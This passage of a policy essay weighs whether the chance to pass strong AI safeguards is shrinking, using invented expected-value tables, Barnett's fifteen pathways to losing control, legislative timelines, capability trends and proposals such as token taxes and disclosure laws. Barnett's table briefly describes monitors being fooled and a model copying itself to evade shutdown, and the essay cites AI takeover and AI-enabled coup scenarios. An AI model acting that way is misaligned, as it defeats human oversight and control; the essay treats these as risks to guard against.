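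With these numbers, waiting is better than the ceiling if the chance of a strong law later is above about 35%. So anyone who thinks strong laws will become harder to pass has more reason to accept a flawed law now, even a ceiling. The floor is better than waiting in both rows. But if companies have captured the law so thoroughly that it does harm (a value of −10), waiting is best in every case.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A weak law can also make a strong one more likely, as when the failures of the 1887 railroad law built support for the 1906 one. In that case, acting early is better even with a ceiling. The figures also leave out what happens in the meantime. If a disaster is likely within a few years, a weak law now may be worth more than 30.

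### Making capture harder

Some of the risk depends on details that legislators can easily change. King would let the Commerce Department raise or lower the computing threshold and would apply the strictest duties to a company that met either the revenue test or the spending test. The government could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The companies could still pay into the fund.

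Expertise outside the industry costs more. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society with funding that doesn't depend on the industry. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Commerce Department's testing centre. The FRONTIER Act allows expert panels to advise on licensing auditors, but without funding, the people most able to serve on them will be those whose employers have an interest in the result.

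Public records would show who asked for what. The bill exempts audit reports held by the government from freedom of information requests. Companies must publish their own redacted copies, and government officials can challenge a redaction, but journalists and researchers cannot. Legislators could let outsiders challenge redactions too, and require the new office to publish a list of its meetings with companies.

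A time limit can help too, depending on which part of the law expires. In the June draft, both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. If only the freeze lapsed, the audits would continue, and the companies would have to get a new law past every veto point to restore the freeze.

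## How sharply is the window closing, and how could anyone tell?

The case for accepting a weak law now depends on how fast the chance of passing a strong one is falling, if it is falling at all. People who warn of a closing window rarely say how fast they think it is closing. The chance could hold steady and then collapse, or shrink a little every year. It could also recover after each scandal, or rise as people see what AI is doing to their jobs and towns.

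### A cliff, a slope, a cycle or a rise

The table illustrates these four possibilities with invented numbers. Each figure under a date is the chance that Congress passes a particular safeguard if reformers try in that two-year term.

| Shape | 2027–28 | 2029–30 | 2031–32 | 2033–34 | 2035–36 | Passed by 2036 if reformers try every term | Passed by 2036 if they start in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
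| Cliff | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 20% |
| Slope | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% |
| Cycle | 5% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 58% | 37% |
| Rise | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 71% | 66% |

Reformers who do not act in the first two terms reduce their chance of success by 29 percentage points if that chance is heading for a sharp drop, but by only 5 points if it is rising.

They could not tell which shape they faced by counting failed bills. Five failures in a row would happen 52% of the time on the slope and 29% of the time on the rise, so ten years of defeat would less than double the odds of the slope against the rise. Until 2033, nobody could tell the cliff from a steady 20%.

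If the window is closing suddenly, we would see single events that permanently remove an option. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* came close, because it ended most of Congress's power to protect independent commissions from the president. Replacing soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person would be a much larger event of this kind.

If the window is closing gradually, comparable bills would win fewer votes each year or pass in weaker forms. AI laws have lost some of their strictest provisions since 2024, but the share of AI bills that companies stop has not grown.

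In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in which an event alarms people, they discover what a solution would cost, and they lose interest before the problem is solved. If AI follows this pattern, news coverage and new bills will jump after an incident and fall back within a year or two, though laws passed at the peak may last longer.

If support for safeguards is on a lasting rise, it should grow between incidents too. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), says that concern about AI's harms has spread across the country and helped elect a Congress that promises federal action. This could reflect either a lasting rise or the peak of a cycle. If voters still care as much in 2028 without a new scandal, a lasting rise will look more likely.

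### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett's paper gives the most detailed account of what might close the window. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided they had to.

Barnett's plan would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would move AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermined the limit, and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett lists 15 ways in which the plan could become impossible and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

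| Group | Pathway | What would go wrong | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips cannot be tracked | Smuggling, hidden stockpiles, countries that refuse inspection | Difficult |
| | New chips cannot be tracked | Production spreads beyond the few factories that now make nearly all of them | Difficult |
| | Monitoring is subverted | Someone fools the monitors, or governments stop trusting them | Reversible |
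| Training limits | Distributed training | Many small clusters train one model together | Difficult |
| | Algorithmic progress | The same ability takes less computing power each year | Almost impossible |
| | New methods | Models become more capable by running for longer, for example | Almost impossible |
| | Research restrictions fail | Researchers move abroad or work in secret, or AI does the research | Difficult |
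| Dangerous models | Development | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| | Release | The model's files become public or thieves take them | Almost impossible |
| | Autonomous release | A model copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence and public support | The economy relies on AI, or people like it too much to limit it | Difficult |
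| | AI company influence | Companies lobby and use AI to sway opinion | Reversible |
| | Countries refuse inspection | Rivals do not trust one another | Reversible |
| | Weak enforcement | Governments will not punish violations | Reversible |
| | Geopolitical change | More countries lead in AI, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

Trained models get the worst ratings because they are easy to copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Even a company that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival government that it had.

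Barnett also argues that nobody can see a point of no return in advance. His figures for algorithmic progress show why. Estimates of how much the computing power needed for the same ability falls each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and governments cannot find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Developers could train the model on an undetectable cluster after a little over six years at the slow rate, or after 20 months at the fast rate.

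He concludes that governments should act early and recommends measures that he thinks cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures would preserve the option of stopping AI development later without stopping it now.

### If politics is the easier part to reverse

Barnett rates four pathways as reversible, and three of them are political. One of the three is the influence of AI companies, which is central to the closing-window argument. He does not argue for that rating at length, but history gives it some support, since slaveholders and railroads lost influence they once had.

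If he is right, a later Congress could still pass a public wealth fund or an AI dividend that had lost an earlier vote, and still collect the money. The main reason to hurry would then be the harm people suffer while they wait.

Limits on training are different because a temporary political defeat can have permanent effects. Suppose companies could block such a limit for eight years, until a scandal ended their influence over Congress. By then, in the slow case above, the limit would have been unenforceable for almost two years.

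The pathways also reinforce each other. In Barnett's account, company influence worsens society's dependence on AI, and that dependence increases the companies' influence. So influence that legislators could reverse in 2028 may help create a dependence they would struggle to reverse in 2038.

Reversing company influence also requires someone with the power to do it, and Barnett leaves aside whether ordinary people could still make their governments want to restrain AI. If they have lost much of their leverage by the time they try, company influence may be harder to reverse than it looks now. His rating seems reasonable for the next few elections but much less certain for a largely automated economy.

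### A point of no return for whom?

The idea that the deadline for action could pass unnoticed is older than the current fight over regulation. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that people planning around AI risk should care less about the day AI systems take control than about the day it becomes too late to prevent it, which might come years earlier. Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

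He gives three examples:

- A company has built a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to make safe. It is still contained, but competitors will soon release their own.
- Weaker AI systems are earning so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing down.
- AI persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

In his example about money, which is close to the closing-window argument, Kokotajlo imagines people wishing they had built a political movement while opposition was weaker. He also allows that control might slip away over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case the window would close gradually, with no single date to find. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he expected AI persuasion to improve gradually while defences against it improved too, so that people's collective judgement would get worse, though not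 massively.

His definition is about what a particular group can still do, so the date depends on who they are and what tools they have. A campaign that can only lobby Congress may run out of options once 41 senators are firmly against it. One that can also use state ballots, lawsuits and strikes has more time. Also, political will comes and goes, so anyone who claims a political window will close for good has to explain why it could not reopen.

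### How long a law takes

Two laws show how slowly AI regulation moves. The New York dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Stage | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
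|---|---|---|
| Introduced or proposed | 5 March 2025 | 21 April 2021 |
| Legislators' final approval | 12 June 2025 | 21 May 2024 |
| Signed, or entered into force | 19 December 2025 | 1 August 2024 |
| Main enforcement begins | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Last major rules apply | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Time from proposal to enforcement | 22 months | 63 months |

Most of the delay in New York came after the legislature passed the bill, which took 14 weeks. The governor took six months to sign it, and the law will take effect more than a year after that. Legislators could shorten this last stage without changing any veto points, though companies would have less time to prepare. New York has used the wait to get ready. Its registration portal is already open, and on 17 November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to the National Law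 Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

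At that rate, the time horizon would double six times in the 22 months between the RAISE Act's introduction and its enforcement, growing almost 70-fold. Over the EU AI Act's 63 months, even if it doubled only every seven months, it would double nine times, growing about 500-fold.

There are several reasons to discount these numbers, which make legislators look very slow. METR's tests measure some kinds of work much better than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results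 useful.

Models also do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on its own research, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the true task length at which agents succeed half the time is about three hours, that is about one-thirteenth of a 40-hour week. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this kind of gap is widening.

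OpenAI's figures still show quick progress. By October its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, a higher rate than they had reached in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

AI research may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

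The largest gap in the comparison is between what AI can do and what Congress will do. A doubling in the length of tasks that models can handle does not cause a proportional loss of votes for a safeguard. Companies first have to adopt the models, reorganise around them and turn the profits into influence, and METR does not measure how long each step takes.

Speed matters most for laws that set technical thresholds. The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At the slower of Barnett's rates, a model that needed exactly that much when legislators introduced the bill will need about an eighth as much when the law takes effect, so a developer could then build an equally capable model without being covered. A tax on company shares would not go out of date in this way.

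### What to measure

Better evidence about how sharply the window is closing would have to cover people's leverage as well as AI's abilities. The table lists five indicators, with a recent American baseline where one exists. Later readings would matter more than the baselines.

| Indicator | What it would show | Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of business output | Whether firms still depend on workers | About 54% in 2025, the lowest since 1947 | Most of the fall since 2000 came before modern chatbots |
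| Share of federal revenue from taxes on work | Whether the government still depends on workers | Between a third and about four-fifths | Income tax also falls on investment income |
| Employment in jobs exposed to AI | Whether AI is replacing people | By mid-2025, down 13% for workers aged 22–25, relative to less exposed jobs | Covers a small part of the workforce |
| Firms using AI | How many businesses would resist limits | About 4% in 2023 and 9% in mid-2025 | Counts light use and heavy use alike |
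| Government reliance on a few suppliers | Whether the state could afford to confront AI companies | No regular figure seems to exist | Agencies may not know how hard switching would be |

The labour share figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and covers businesses outside farming. It fits poorly with Kulveit and colleagues' description of labour's share of GDP as stable for a century, partly because the two measures cover different parts of the economy. The lower figure for tax revenue counts only payroll taxes, and the upper one adds all individual income tax. The employment figure comes from the first version, published in August 2025, of a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The figures for firms come from a Census Bureau survey. The bureau has since changed its question, so newer results are not directly comparable.

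Reliance on suppliers may be the most important of the five and is the worst measured. The Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, but contract size is a poor measure of how hard it would be to do without the supplier. More usefully, OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A government could ask its tax office and its army the same question every year.

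Economic indicators alone cannot show whether the window is closing or opening, because a falling labour share could weaken workers or make them angry enough to vote for change. Somebody would also have to measure whether laws are getting harder to pass, for example by introducing the same bill in many states every two years. If 20 states considered it and each had a 25% chance of passing it, about five would. Two or fewer would do so only 9% of the time, so a result that low would be a real warning. States copy one another, which would make the test less precise, but reformers would still learn much more from it than from one vote in Congress.

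Some of the most useful evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Without such a law, the companies decide what to release.

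### Now or never, again

People have made urgent claims like this before. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy, calling it a choice "between the quick and the dead". The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. As Baruch had warned, the chance to prevent a nuclear arms race was lost, but he was wrong to suggest there would be no later chances to limit the danger. In 1968 governments agreed on a treaty that helped keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons.

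Nobody seems to have checked systematically how often "now or never" claims turn out to be true. People who make such claims seldom give a date. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in 2025 that the window for shaping AI was "rapidly narrowing", without saying what would show that it had closed. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to METR's report on Anthropic, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "we are running out of time", though he listed several ways he could be wrong.

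Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March, she said this already looked much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Someone who expects the window to close could make a similar forecast, for example that after 2032 no state will pass a law giving the public a share of AI profits.

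Barnett's claim that nobody can see the deadline makes his argument hard to test, since no evidence could show that there was still time. He may still be right, and a low-cost precaution can be justified without much certainty. If it costs 1 to track chips and doing so preserves an option worth 100, tracking is worthwhile when the chance of losing the option by waiting is more than 1%. If the measure cost 50, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

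The best-known objection to acting early comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

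The EU AI Act shows that an AI law passed quickly can miss important systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later. Legislators added them during negotiations. If the EU had passed the law within a year, the law would have missed the systems that people now worry about most.

Half of Collingridge's dilemma is the closing-window argument, that a technology gets harder to control over time, so the dilemma doesn't favour waiting. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct and to look for signs that they were wrong. That advice is hard to reconcile with entrenchment.

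## What should come first if the window may close?

Reformers have to choose what to campaign for before anyone knows how fast the window is closing. But they can work out how low the chance of passing a law later would have to be for acting now to be better.

### Act now or wait?

In an invented example, a good safeguard is worth 100 and a flawed one, which does harm, is worth −20. A law that reformers push for now has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, it has a 60% chance of being good, because few people yet understand what it needs to do. Acting now is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20) = 26.

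A later law would have a 90% chance of being good, so it would be worth 88 if it passed. Waiting is better only if its chance of passing is more than 26 ÷ 88, or about 30%. Waiting would still be better if that chance fell from 50% to 35%.

The table shows how the answer moves when the assumptions change.

| What changes | Value of acting now | Value of a later law, if it passes | Waiting is better if its chance of passing is above |
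|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 88 | 30% |
| A flawed law is worth −100 | 10 | 80 | 13% |
| An early law has only a 30% chance of being good | 8 | 88 | 9% |
| Delay costs a quarter of a later law's value | 26 | 66 | 39% |
| Legislators soon correct half of flawed early laws | 38 | 88 | 43% |
| The same, but opponents gut 30% of good early laws | 29 | 88 | 33% |
| Reformers can try again if they fail now | 26, plus the second try | 88 | 59% |

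The case for passing a law early is stronger if legislators can amend it later, but only while the people amending it want it to work. If AI companies gain the power to block new laws, they will also find it easier to weaken existing ones. An easily amended law is therefore most valuable to people who doubt that the window will close. Technical details are an exception and should stay easy to amend, since *The Digital Gorilla* is probably right that heavy-handed AI rules tend to become outdated.

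The last row shows that if a failed attempt has no downside, reformers should try now unless the later chance is above 59%, however poor their chances are today. Even a bill with a 2% chance would be worth introducing. But real campaigns use up money, volunteers and favours, so reformers can't push hard for everything at once.

### A rule for choosing the order

Suppose reformers can run one campaign in each two-year term. They want a law that makes political donors disclose their spending, worth 10, and a public wealth fund, worth 100. The disclosure law has a 40% chance of passing this term and 35% next term. The fund has a 15% chance this term and 12% next term, or 22% next term if the disclosure law is already in force. (These numbers are invented too.)

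Disclosure should go first, even though the fund is worth ten times as much. If disclosure goes first, it contributes 4, and the fund, with an average chance of 16%, contributes 16, for a total of 20. If the fund goes first, it contributes 15 and disclosure contributes 3.5, for a total of 18.5.

If the fund's chance next term will drop to 5%, or 15% with disclosure in force, the fund should go first, by 18.5 to 13. It should also go first, though only by 16.75 to 16, if the original chances hold but opponents repeal half of all disclosure laws before the laws do any good.

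Reformers should therefore start with the measures whose chance of passing is falling fastest, that last once passed, and that make later measures easier to pass. The table rates six proposals by this rule. The ratings are judgements, and they put the first three ahead.

| Proposal | Is its chance of passing falling? | Would it last? | Would it help later safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in the armed forces and police | Probably, as they come to rely on AI | Police limits often don't | Yes, because people could still refuse orders |
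| Disclosure of political money | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Reporting duties and public expertise | No, but expertise takes years to build | The duties might, but budgets can be cut | Yes |
| Taxes on AI use | No, it seems to be rising | Better once people receive the money | Partly |
| Competition law | Unclear | Companies can merge again | Yes, if it divides the opponents |
| Public ownership | It is very low already | Depends on who holds the votes | Only if the public can vote its shares |

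### Soldiers and police

The reforms of 1832 and 1919 depended on people who could riot or refuse orders. An AI-run army or police force could remove that possibility, and a later legislature might not be able to restore it. Generals who have not yet handed decisions to AI may support limits that protect their own role, but they will have less reason to once their forces are built around AI.

The safeguards to enact first include Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposals against AI-enabled coups. They also include the suggestion in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) that governments should use only AI systems that follow the law. Researchers would test how reliably a system refused illegal orders, and legislators would bar officials from using systems that did badly. Congress could put this rule in its annual defence bill.

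This would do little against a leader who could make the order legal first. Someone would also have to test classified systems. A government that fears a rival's army will resist any rule that slows its own. The first version is therefore likely to be weak, but it would still preserve some leverage if it kept human commanders in place.

Limits on policing are easier to pass because a city council can enact them, but they are also easier to undo. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in 2020. In 2022, as violent crime rose, the council let them use it again for serious offences.

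### Political money

Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofit arms of the two AI networks do not have to. A disclosure law would therefore expose donors to both AI safety campaigns and industry campaigns.

Congress has come close to requiring groups that spend money on elections to name their large donors. The DISCLOSE Act, which would have done this, got 59 votes in the Senate in September 2010, one short of the 60 it needed. In 2022 it got 49, mostly because Democrats held fewer seats, so the drop is weak evidence of AI money's influence. The Supreme Court ruled out limits on companies' independent political spending in 2010, but eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements in the same case.

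Disclosure let OpenAI's employees object to Greg Brockman's donations, though it did not stop Leading the Future from spending heavily. Lobbying reports would be more useful if companies also had to state their position on each bill, which would be a small burden. The main objection to disclosure is that named donors may face harassment, a serious concern for small donors but much less so for those who give millions.

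### Knowing enough to regulate

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time preparing to regulate well, an approach they call "radical optionality". Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Barnett gives a similar reason for tracking chips early.

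They recommend that companies report to the government on their most advanced models and publish the less sensitive information. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it. They also want Congress to establish the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in law and increase its funding. Britain's equivalent gets roughly ten times as much.

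California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock favour a bipartisan federal bill that would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law.

They also want agencies rather than Congress to define which models a law covers. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have gone out of date quickly. A few months after Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and failed runs. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill.

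One objection is that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't rule this out, but he expects companies to benefit anyway if public demand for rules surges, because a competent regulator could respond in a more targeted way. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because the government could abuse them, and they cite its attempts to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. A duty to send reports gives officials much less power to abuse than emergency powers would.

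The larger problem is that their plan preserves the government's ability to regulate, while the closing-window argument is about the public's ability to make the government regulate. In 2035, a well-staffed agency could know exactly what was wrong, yet Congress could lack the votes to fix it. If human influence declines slowly, there might also never be a moment when everyone agrees that action is needed.

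Two changes would improve the plan. Legislators could use what Winter and Bullock call if-then rules, which take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, without needing a new majority. They could also require reports on measures of human influence, such as how many soldiers and officials AI has replaced and how hard it would be for an agency to change suppliers.

### Taxing AI before governments depend on it

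*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and that companies already use to bill customers. At a 10% rate, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. Each country would tax the AI use within its borders, so countries without AI companies of their own would also get revenue.

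Supporters of the tax want governments to pass it before AI revenue turns them into rentier states with little reason to look after their citizens. But the tax could itself make governments depend on AI revenue, unless they paid the money directly to citizens.

The proposal also exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else, because taxing it would discourage investment. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would then pay no tax on the tokens it used, so the tax would do little to stop firms from replacing workers. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also favour taxing final services rather than productive investment. They think some tax reforms make sense now and others would do harm until AI is far more autonomous.

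Enforcement is also difficult because only the AI company can see everything its model generates, so it could under-report. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose that cloud companies check the token counts. If that failed, a standard charge would apply to each type of model, and auditors could inspect the model as a last resort. Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that the first two methods don't work yet. Companies that ran a freely available model on their own chips would escape all three methods.

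A bill that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced in August 2026 avoids some of these problems. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. Casar said in a New York Times interview, excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that this would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in building and care.

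A tax that starts low and rises automatically if AI causes mass unemployment is a sensible answer to uncertainty, because it stays small if the unemployment never comes. If it does come, opponents would have to get Congress to repeal a tax the government was already collecting. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest instead that the tax might start only when AI profits become enormous, which would give companies years to remove it before anyone benefited.

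In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes putting the revenue in a lockbox and deciding later how to spend it on displaced workers. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo and says it would pay a 10% tax. Postponing the spending decision could make the law easier to pass, but nobody would yet be receiving payments they would fight to keep.

Taxes also look like the least dangerous proposal to delay. Akin, a law firm, reports in its client briefing *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) that Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from January, has drafted a tax on data centre services. Two Republican senators have bills against data centre tax breaks. Akin also treats Democratic control of both Congress and the White House after 2028 as a serious possibility. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites a poll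 in which 64% of swing-state voters supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, although a campaign group published the poll.

Smaller countries may have less time. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and it could do the same to countries that tax tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that groups of countries, such as the EU, adopt a token tax together.

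### Breaking companies up or buying in

Competition policy would make the companies easier to resist, since smaller companies tend to leave the lobbying to one another. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework under which no company could own both AI models and the infrastructure they run on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) says that any AI company worth $1 billion or more would also need a charter approved by Congress and renewed every ten years.

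The framework would make the veto points work against the companies, because a company would lose its right to operate if Congress did nothing, whereas today inaction usually suits it. But every large AI company's whole value would then depend on a vote, so each would spend heavily to influence it. An established company could also try to persuade 41 senators to block a rival's charter. The framework does not yet define an AI company, and nobody has introduced it as a bill.

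Regulators can bring cases under existing competition law without waiting for Congress, though a break-up may not last. The government split up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, creating seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, one of them had bought three of the others and AT&T itself.

Public ownership has more support than the poor odds of Sanders's bill suggest. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the federal government acquired its stakes in these companies without congressional approval. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), Altman has discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, with other leading companies contributing similar stakes to a public fund.

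By Sanders's figures, a 5% stake in the largest AI companies would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American roughly $100. Unless the public's shares carried real voting power, a fund holding that stake would do little for human influence. It might even reduce it, because the government would profit when the companies did and politicians could say that the public already had its share. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government becomes a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

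Critics say Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad, Columbia Gorge News reports. The bill would do more for human influence than a 5% fund because it includes voting shares. It would also force large companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest. But it is so unlikely to pass that waiting would hardly reduce its chances, so the next two years are better spent writing a detailed draft and opposing a small fund without voting shares.

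### Other ideas of what comes first

Some people put control of the technology before human influence over the economy. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to start by building an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI later, as its *Summary* sets out. People who hold this view accept that a window is closing, but they reject the premise that early rules on taxes or ownership are worth having, since such rules would be useless to people who had lost control of AI altogether. If that danger is close, the off switch should come first. Reporting duties and public expertise would help both to control AI and to protect human influence.

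People who put growth first also reject this premise, but because they expect early rules to do more harm than good, as Winter and Bullock agree nuclear power regulation arguably did. Many also doubt that people will lose leverage, because earlier machines eventually created new jobs. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out how long that can take. In Britain, real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. British workers later gained higher wages and the vote, but the industrial economy still needed their labour, and the closing-window argument depends on an AI economy not needing it.

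Others want to wait for evidence. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* accepts that AI may justify tax changes later, but calls the forecasts behind current proposals overconfident. People who want to wait consider it unproven that companies are gaining the power to block laws and that ordinary people are losing leverage. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives some historical support for waiting. The welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax all came in response to major economic changes, sometimes belatedly. But those governments needed workers, taxpayers and, in wartime, soldiers, which gave ordinary people leverage. A tax that rises with unemployment may satisfy both sides, since they can support it without agreeing on a forecast.

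Finally, reformers could build public support before they draft any laws. Those who prefer this expect people's leverage to grow as the harm becomes visible, at least for some years, so they reject the premise that it is shrinking now. Their best evidence is the midterm votes on data centres. In the invented example, waiting would be the better choice if a four-year campaign raised the later chance of passing from 20% to 35%.

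Even so, it would be a mistake to wait until the public is ready before drafting safeguards. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal for European governments, expects the political window to open later, as the risks become apparent, and argues that those who prepare early can use it better. If a scandal or a wave of layoffs creates a majority for safeguards that lasts a few months, legislators will pass whatever bill is ready, and companies will certainly have drafted one.
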